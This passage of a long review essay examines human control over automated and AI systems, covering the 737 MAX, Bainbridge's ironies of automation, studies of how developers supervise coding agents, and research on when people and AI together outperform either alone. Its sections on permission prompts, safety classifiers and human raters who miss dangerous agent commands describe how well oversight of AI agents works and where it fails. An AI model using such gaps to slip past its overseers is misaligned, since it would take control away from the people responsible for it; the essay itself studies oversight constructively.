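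Experience with coding agents supports Xu on how people work with such systems. Unlike a hammer, an agent can misunderstand an instruction. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 65 per cent said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Agents also ask their users questions, as colleagues do. But Shneiderman is right about responsibility, because when the software fails, the customer will want an explanation from the developer or her employer. A company can design an agent for conversation and still hold a named person responsible for what it does.

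### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down by itself if a single sensor indicated the nose was too high, so one false reading could set it off. In Shneiderman's account, the designers believed the system could not fail. The manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

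The pilots could therefore have had much more control over the same automation if Boeing had told them about it and trained them. This supports Shneiderman's claim that human control and automation can vary separately. The label "excessive automation" fits the case less well, because relying on one sensor is bad engineering at any level of automation. A system that compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed would have been more automated and probably safer.

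Too much human control can also be dangerous. On many jets, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman approves of such locks, although they limit what the pilot can do.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

For a single decision, the old scale is right that more automation means less human control. When a computer decides whether to fire an airbag, the driver doesn't. Automation and control can both be high only because most activities involve many decisions, and a designer can automate some while leaving others to the user. The stages that Sheridan and his colleagues introduced in 2000 already allowed for this, so Shneiderman's framework is less of a break with earlier work than he suggests. The framework also lacks agreed, objective measures of control and autonomy, which Shneiderman leaves to future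 research. Until they exist, a company can call its product highly controllable by choosing which decisions to count.

Automation can also reduce human control through speed, as when trading software acts too fast for its user to interrupt. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that such software could destabilise a whole market. Shneiderman points out that market managers can often repair the damage afterwards if they have adequate records. People who cannot interrupt a system may therefore still be able to reverse its effects, but some effects, such as a plane crash, are irreversible.

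A slower problem develops over months and years. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left the operator to do the rest, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. She argued that automation itself makes people worse at both tasks.

People cannot reliably monitor an automated system because their attention fades. In experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the attention problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

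Taking over from automation fails because operators' skill and knowledge fade too. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only monitored the plant for years may perform like a beginner, and she has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. She also doesn't know the plant's current state well enough. Operators of manual plants used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency she may have only a few seconds to do so. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

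The operator may not even have a standard for judging the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task.

A system that begins with high automation and high human control can therefore lose that control even if nobody changes the machine. Shneiderman mentions both the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying alert, but only as open questions.

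Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A computer that people have to check should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. It should also fail obviously, because an automatic system that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down when a fault occurs. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

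Her short paper draws on scattered studies and examples from industry, and does not measure how quickly control declines. It also concerns plants where little goes wrong for long periods. Coding agents are constantly active and often make mistakes, so one might expect their users to stay more alert.

### How people supervise coding agents

A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer, and may ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including use of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between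 the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and watch the agent, intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. A count of interruptions also doesn't measure how often somebody should have interrupted but did not.

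In practice, human control tends to fall as agents take on more. Most turns are short, and the median is about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, before becoming somewhat shorter. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and found that it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

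Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on how well people judge permission requests. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

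The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default, so outsiders should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures. But Bainbridge would have predicted the decline over a session, although the cause here was too many similar-looking requests rather than too little happening, as with her operators. Asking less often would solve only part of the problem, since people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

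Even among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The figure was 67 per cent for other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally looked less closely at the requests they received. For six of the seven types of action, those who worked on safety-critical systems approved requests without close review more often than other developers did.

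Differences between developers accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they allowed, while differences between activities accounted for only 2 per cent. Developers who inspected the exact changes in the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without careful review. This may be because inspecting the changes gives them something concrete to check, or because cautious people do both.

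All of this comes from developers' own reports. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast, and they did not aim for a representative sample. The survey is still useful for showing the effort that supervision takes, which usage records cannot measure. Agents reduced the workload for 83 per cent of the developers, but 63 per cent found at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

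### Control over hundreds of steps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Each instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a clinic's appointment system, and the agent needs 300 steps. If she has to approve each step and takes 20 seconds each time, she will spend 100 minutes on approvals. Well before the end, she will have passed the point where the testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty. She would therefore have very little actual control over the agent, even though approving every step gives her authority over everything it does.

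She can do better by deciding in advance what the agent may access and do. For example, it could work on a copy of the system with no real patient records and no way to send messages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found developers starting their oversight at this stage, while configuring the agent and planning the task.

She should then examine the plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the difference in care is smaller than these figures suggest. But a plan is also easier for her to judge, because she knows how the clinic books appointments and may have no opinion about an individual command.

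A coding agent should stop when its instructions are unclear and before it changes critical or security-sensitive code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers wanted it to stop for unclear instructions, and 65 per cent wanted it to stop before such changes. After the agent finishes, the developer needs to be able to see what it changed and restore the old version.

Some actions, such as emailing a patient, cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, a task of 300 steps would contain two or three, few enough for the person overseeing it to consider each one properly. The rate at a clinic could be quite different, and software would first have to identify the irreversible steps correctly.

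In more than half of their responses, developers said they would give agents more autonomy if the agents were bounded, observable or reversible. Much the same qualities make the phone camera easy to control. But only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would struggle to work out what had gone wrong.

Some developers hand part of the supervision to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who use one agent to notice when another gets stuck, or have agents review code several times before a person looks at it. These developers also think that agents and people catch different kinds of errors. Anthropic's experiment offers little support for this, since people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. But those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas developers mostly intervene because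 an agent has misunderstood what they want. A checking agent may also miss the misunderstanding if the developer never wrote down what they wanted.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, although its testers were poor at recognising dangerous permission requests. The testers might do better with more time and a clear view of the consequences, but the experiment did not test this. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm is broken, and the same question applies to the classifier. An employer with a legal duty of human oversight could run the same kind of trial on its staff, but not too often, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that seems to fail frequently.

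## When a person and an AI together outperform either alone

If Anthropic had combined its testers' refusals with its classifier, the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone and 13.6 per cent for the testers alone. The combination would have done far better than the testers, but it would have taken a lot of human effort to improve on the classifier by about half a percentage point. Many studies of AI assistance compare the combination only with people working alone, which makes it look more useful.

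### Gain and synergy

Suppose that a person scores *H* on a set of tasks when working alone, an AI scores *A*, and the two together score *T*, with higher scores being better. Then:

- gain over the unaided person = *T* − *H*
- synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

Synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, is positive only if the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. It is never larger than the gain over the unaided person, and it can be negative even when that gain is large, because the AI alone may do better still.

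A hospital that may not legally leave a diagnosis to a machine has good reason to care whether AI helps its doctors do better than they would alone. But if an employer is free to use the AI alone, and the AI does better work than the person and AI together, the employer has a reason to replace the person even if the AI improves her work. Positive synergy, meaning that the two together outperform either alone, gives the employer a reason to keep her that doesn't depend on law or kindness.

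### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and found 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the meta-analysis pooled 370 results.

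The experiments measured different things, such as diagnostic accuracy and errors in price estimates. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it. The measure has no units, so nobody can convert a pooled *g* back into percentage points of accuracy.

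| Comparison | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
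| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people considerably, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, people gained even more from its help than usual (0.74), but synergy was also most negative. A study that reported only the gain would therefore show its best results in cases where the AI would have done better without the person.

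The finding for creation tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can come up with the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was positive (0.22), but with so few results the true figure could easily be negative.

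Two popular remedies made no significant difference on average: showing people how confident the AI was, and explaining its answers.

Results varied widely around these averages, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where combining them might be most useful. All of the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, several generations before the language models of 2026, so the exact averages are weak evidence about current systems. The dependence on whether the person or the AI is stronger is more likely to last, because it follows partly from arithmetic.

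### Birds and hotel reviews

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The AI improved people's accuracy more on reviews (by 14 points, against 9 for birds), but people with the AI were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone on that task, whereas on birds they were 9 points more accurate than people alone, who had outperformed the AI.

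We can estimate how much better the pairs could have done by supposing that a perfect referee picks the right answer whenever either party has it. The referee would fail only when both are wrong. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent of the bird images (0.19 × 0.27) and about 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27), so the referee would score about 95 per cent on birds and 88 per cent on reviews.

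That is 14 points above the better of the two working alone for birds and 15 points for reviews, so the potential gain was about the same. People achieved most of that gain with the birds but none of it with the reviews, because they could not tell when the AI was right about a review.

The same assumption lets us estimate how often people had to choose correctly when only one of the two, person or AI, was right. With the birds, this happens in about 36 per cent of cases, and in 61 per cent of those the person is right. To beat her own score, she must therefore choose correctly in more than 61 per cent of these cases, which is what she would achieve by always trusting herself. A team score of 90 per cent implies that people chose correctly in about 86 per cent of them. With the reviews, exactly one is right in about 48 per cent of cases, and in 69 per cent of those it is the AI. People chose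 correctly in only about 60 per cent of them, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

However, the referee's score overstates what a person and an AI could achieve together. Someone who tossed a coin for each review would be right half the time, yet a perfect referee choosing between the coin and the AI would score 86.5 per cent. Most of the apparent room for improvement in the reviews was therefore luck that nobody could have recognised in advance.

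### Two conditions for synergy

The calculation generalises. Let *d* be the share of cases in which exactly one party is right, *p* the share of those cases that the pair settles correctly, and *q* the share in which the stronger party is right. If the final answer is always one of the two original answers, then:

synergy = *d* × (*p* − *q*)

A person and an AI can outperform either alone only if they make different errors (*d* above zero), usually because they have different information or skills. They must also settle their disagreements correctly more often than they would by always trusting the stronger party (*p* above *q*). This is difficult when one party is much stronger, because always trusting that party would already settle most disagreements correctly (*q* is high).

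Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version. Provided that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, a pair achieves synergy if and only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than she rejects its correct answers, and the AI corrects her errors more often than it leads her to abandon correct answers. Neither condition includes the overall accuracy of the person or the AI, so a more accurate AI doesn't guarantee a better team.

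Independent errors are also less common than one might hope. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how good an AI's forecasts are can combine them with her own and be certain of improving on her own. In their basic model, she can do so only if *γ* < *δv*, where *γ* is the most that her errors and the AI's might vary together, *δ* is the least that the AI's forecasts might vary with the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, *γ* is negative and any real signal from the AI will help. If they make similar errors, the condition is hardest for a good forecaster to meet, because her *v* is small.

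They then compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. For predicted results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian reduced the correlation to −0.34 for the experiments and 0.50 for the events. Even so, adding the AI's forecasts to properly calibrated human ones improved accuracy by only a few per cent for the experiments, and hardly at all for the events.

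### Doctors who kept to their own answers

When a person and an AI disagree, the person can err in two ways. Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's output when it is right and the person's own answer is wrong. Both occur in practice, and a remedy for one can easily cause the other.

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final diagnosis. Five used a simulated AI, and the spinal and colorectal studies used real tools. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often doctors who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer and how often doctors who were right kept theirs when the AI's answer differed.

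| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflamed lesions in the bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
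| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The pattern from the meta-analysis holds in every row. Doctors and AI together outperformed either alone in the three studies where doctors were better than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was better.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that those four failures came from underreliance, meaning that doctors lost accuracy by ignoring good advice. In all four studies, doctors nearly always kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, but they switched in well under half of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

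This may also help to explain the meta-analysis's findings. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a preference for one's own answer would produce a similar pattern, because it does more harm the more often that answer is wrong.

The spinal study's nine-point synergy may not hold in a larger trial. The study contained only 288 decisions, and in 26 of them the doctors abandoned an answer that they and the AI had agreed on. The abandoned answer was correct in 16 of those cases.

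### Raters who repeated the AI's mistakes

Overreliance on AI was the main problem in an experiment on AI safety work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was being deceptive. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that current models often get wrong. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

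People working alone answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. That score would have been about 87 per cent if their errors had been independent, but they often got the same questions wrong. Their errors still overlapped less than those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person added more new information than another AI would have.

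The researchers then gave raters one of two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without marking its top choice. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's.

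These averages combine a rise in raters' accuracy where the AI was right and a steep fall where it was wrong. The fall is a problem for anyone who employs people to catch an AI's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with it. With Gemini, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Raters without help recognised 89.7 per cent of one set of unsafe plans, but only 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

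When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong, raters seldom chose the right one, even though it was on the list. On a set of questions about lying, they chose it 11 per cent of the time. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one large set of questions it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself.

Shi and colleagues also left people's answers unchanged and had software choose between the human answer and the AI's. Sonnet was right on about 55 per cent of the questions that only one side got right, so software that chose correctly slightly more often than that would have beaten both. Across 260 combinations of data and method, the average result was 0.3 points worse than the better source, even though the researchers counted only the best selection rule for each combination. The main obstacle was that neither the model's confidence nor the raters' agreement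 was a good guide to who was right.

The researchers did not design the comparison between raters with and without help to establish cause, and the raters were online workers, not safety specialists. On two sets of questions, the assistants lacked the web search that the AI had when it answered alone. But the shift towards the AI's errors appeared with both methods and both models.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. The seven medical studies did this. In five of them, doctors who were wrong mostly kept their answer even when the AI was right, while in the colorectal and spinal studies they usually switched. Asking first may protect independent judgement, but it can also make people harder to persuade, so it is safest in tasks where people are already at least as good as the AI. Another option, which had some success in earlier research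 on fact-checking, is to give people search results and evidence without the AI's verdict, so that they examine the evidence rather than agree with the AI.

### Learning when to trust the AI

People can't learn when an AI is reliable if they never find out which answers were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most experiments gave participants no such feedback. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on the right answers.

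With this feedback, average synergy was slightly positive (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly negative (−0.17), but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. The contrast was clearer when the AI explained its answers. Average synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One possible reason is that an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and people learn which explanations to believe only through feedback. This would also account for the earlier finding that explanations make no difference on average.

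No study in the collection varied feedback at random, and only 24 results combined it with explanations. Experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time and found that the effect's direction stayed the same, but they agree that only new experiments can settle the matter.

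Many workplaces also resemble the experiments without feedback. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, and a website can rarely confirm that a hotel review was fake. An employer who wants synergy may have to collect a sample of cases with known answers and let staff practise on them.

### Managing a shop's stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom game in which 69 participants managed the stock of a single product over many periods. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. The game gave quick feedback, since participants saw the demand after every order and could adjust.

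A conventional formula calculated a recommended order from past demand. In some games a language model also saw the recommendation, considered things like the season and the type of product, and proposed its own order with reasons. Each participant played up to three games, each under a different arrangement that the researchers assigned at random. The scores are profits on a standardised scale:

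- formula alone: 0.376
- person with the formula: 0.466
- language model with the formula: 0.482
- language model that takes a person's advice every four periods: 0.464
- person who sees the formula and the language model's proposal, and decides every order: 0.534

People who decided every order with the model's help earned about 10 per cent more than the better of the two main alternatives, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is positive synergy in a decision task with a recent language model, even though the model alone did slightly better than the people alone. The "unaided" people had the formula, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with no help.

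Participants tended to overrule the model after sudden jumps in demand and when a change of season was coming. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit, and the model sometimes failed to detect this. Participants noticed and ordered more. They used the same kind of common sense as the model but did not always miss the same things.

Giving occasional advice worked much less well than deciding each order. That result favours close human control, but a game with at most a few dozen orders requires far less attention than an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

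People working with an AI can score higher on average than both the AI and the same people working alone, even if no individual beats both her own solo score and the AI's. Suppose an AI scores 50, and two people score 40 and 60 alone. With the AI, the weaker person copies its answers and scores 50, while the stronger person ignores it and scores 60. Their average rises from 50 to 55, which is also above the AI's score, but the weaker person only matched the AI and the stronger person only matched her own solo score.

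Baek and colleagues could not directly measure how many people achieved synergy, meaning that they did better with the AI than either would alone, because nobody played the same game both with and without the model. Instead, they compared the scores of people who played with it and people who played without it. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score below some level if each were given the better of their own solo score and the AI's, but only 40 per cent of those working with the AI score below it. Then at least 30 per cent must have gained from working together. By this method, they estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people achieved synergy, depending on the game.

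These are minimum figures, so the true shares could be higher, but the minimums are probably overstated. The method uses the largest gap between two groups, and small groups will show some gap by chance even if nobody gains. With about twenty people in each group, that gap would typically be nearly 20 percentage points. The average individual synergy was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

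### What accuracy leaves out

Synergy is also an incomplete measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a poor AI and an unskilled person can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. A good average can hide worse results for one group of patients. Synergy also leaves out the resources used, so a team that gains one percentage point by taking three times as long counts as a success. Shi and colleagues found that their raters often took much longer with help without becoming more accurate. Nobody can calculate synergy until the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable,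 alongside its fairness, stability and use of resources.

For many jobs there is no score for the AI alone, so researchers have to choose another comparison. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those with an AI produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker, with better text, while pairs of people produced better images. The meta-analysis found the most promising results for creation tasks like this one, but the comparison with a human partner measures neither synergy nor the gain over working alone.

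### An experiment in pharmaceutical sales

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: A Field Experiment* (Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of the central idea of human-centred AI, conducted at a multinational pharmaceutical company. The researchers divided sales staff into three groups. One worked as usual, one received a standard AI tool, and one received the tool with working arrangements suited to each person's cognitive style. The researchers distinguished what psychologists call "adaptors", who prefer to improve on established methods, from "innovators", who prefer to try new ones. They adjusted work procedures, authority over decisions, training and incentives for each type.

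According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, staff with the tailored version booked 40 per cent more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers, and sold 16 per cent more. Staff with the standard version booked 20 per cent fewer meetings and their sales fell by 20 per cent, so the company would have been better off giving them no AI. A positive average across laboratory experiments therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular workplace will gain.

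Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the standard version gave people conflicting roles and unclear responsibilities. Login records showed that staff in the tailored group changed how they used the AI, which partly explained their better results.

The experiment is strong evidence that the arrangement around a tool can determine whether it helps, but weaker evidence that cognitive style is what matters. The tailored group also had different training, incentives and authority, and no group had these changes without AI, so some of the improvement might have come from better management alone. A useful follow-up would give some adaptors the arrangement meant for innovators, and vice versa, so that everyone received equal attention but only some received a good match.

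Matching people to AI may also be harder than sorting people into two types. *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that people who scored high on openness produced better images but worse text when they worked with an agreeable AI. An extroverted AI improved the work of Latin American participants but worsened the work of East Asian participants. With so many possible pairings, some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, no single AI personality would suit all of a company's staff, or even one employee in all her tasks.

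## Training and testing AI systems as assistants to people

The sales experiment showed how much depends on the way an employer organizes work around a tool, but the developer has already trained the tool to do some things and not others before the employer adopts it. Training adjusts a model to raise or lower some number, so anyone who wants a model that helps people has to turn "help" into something a computer can calculate. Researchers have proposed at least five ways to do this, and a system can score well on any of them while doing things its user wouldn't call help.

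### Acting, asking or staying silent

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed resolving the argument between Shneiderman and Maes by calculating when automatic action is worth the risk of annoying the user. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software and had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

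Let *p* be the probability that she wants the service, and *u* the value to her of each possible outcome. Then:

- expected value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- expected value of not acting = *p* × *u*(don't act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(don't act, unwanted)

The threshold is the value of *p* at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. If *G* is the gain from a wanted action and *C* is the loss from an unwanted one, both relative to doing nothing, then acting is better when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold is *C*/(*G* + *C*). If the user loses 6 from an unwanted appointment and gains 3 from a wanted one, LookOut should act only when *p* is above 6/9, or about 0.67.

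The program can also ask her first. Suppose a question counts as a loss of 1 to her, whether or not she wants the appointment. The program should then stay silent when *p* is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and act when it is above 5/6. If the loss from a question were 2 or more, asking would never be worthwhile.

Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut could also offer less help when it was unsure, such as by showing the user the relevant week if it could not identify the day of a meeting.

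Someone still has to supply the values. LookOut came with defaults, which users could change, or they could set the thresholds directly. The calculation also treats each question separately, although the tenth interruption in an hour is probably more disruptive than the first. The rule is good for considerate automation, but a deeper limitation is that it counts only whether the user wanted the action and gives no value to her taking part. If a program could predict her wishes almost perfectly in every task, the rule would have it do all of them.

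### Handing some cases to a person

Horvitz's rule takes the user's goal as the unknown. In a hospital everyone may agree on the goal, a correct diagnosis, and the unknown is who will get a particular case right. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods called learning to defer, in which a model learns both how to answer and when to leave the answer to a person. A simple version minimises this joint loss, averaged over all cases:

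(1 − *r*) × *ℓ*(*h*, *y*) + *r* × [*ℓ*(*m*, *y*) + *c*]

Here *h* is the model's answer, *m* the person's answer and *y* the correct one. The function *ℓ* gives the penalty for an error, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. The variable *r* is 1 if the model hands the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it. The model should hand over a case when the person's expected penalty plus *c* is smaller than its own expected penalty.

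Training the two parts together can produce a different model from training for accuracy alone. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 of which show a metal implant, and its doctor misreads 10 per cent of both kinds. One model misreads 8 per cent of ordinary scans and 12 per cent of those with implants, making 88 errors. Another misreads 5 per cent of ordinary scans but 30 per cent of those with implants, making 100 errors. The first model is better alone, but if each leaves the scans with implants to the doctor, the first model and the doctor make 84 errors between them, while the second model and the doctor make 60.

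Handing cases to people works only if the model can recognise which ones to hand over, and Shi and colleagues' software was weak at this. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that GPT-5-mini outperformed non-experts by about 19 percentage points on 1,886 questions from nine sources. With a gap that large, only a small share of cases may be worth handing over.

The developer also needs a record of the person's answers under conditions like those she will later work in. A doctor who used to see a mixture of cases may perform differently when the model sends her only the difficult ones. If the model becomes more accurate than she is on every kind of case, the loss is smallest when it sends her none, so training on an objective meant to divide the work between them produces a model that replaces her.

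Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, keep the decision with a person or another agent and train a language model to supply missing information. Suppose an image-recognition model has estimated the probability of heart trouble from a chest X-ray. The language model reads the written radiology report and lists findings that the estimate does not already reflect. Its reward is based on this difference:

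(best expected result with the estimate and the findings) − (best expected result with the estimate alone)

The language model gets no reward for a finding that repeats what the estimate already implies, even if the finding is medically important. It also gets none for a finding that is not in the report, and it gets the full reward for adding nothing when there is nothing useful to add. In one test, the researchers left two lung conditions out of the estimate so that they knew which findings the model should recover. They also report better decisions in controlled studies, including one in which people moderated online content.

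The formula assumes that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the findings, but the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies often failed to do this with an AI's advice. The idea still directly addresses the problem of overlapping errors. Byun and Wilder, who measured that overlap, recommend that developers explicitly train and test language models for the ability to provide complementary information.

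### Learning what the person wants

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe it as a general framework for assistance. Both players try to maximise

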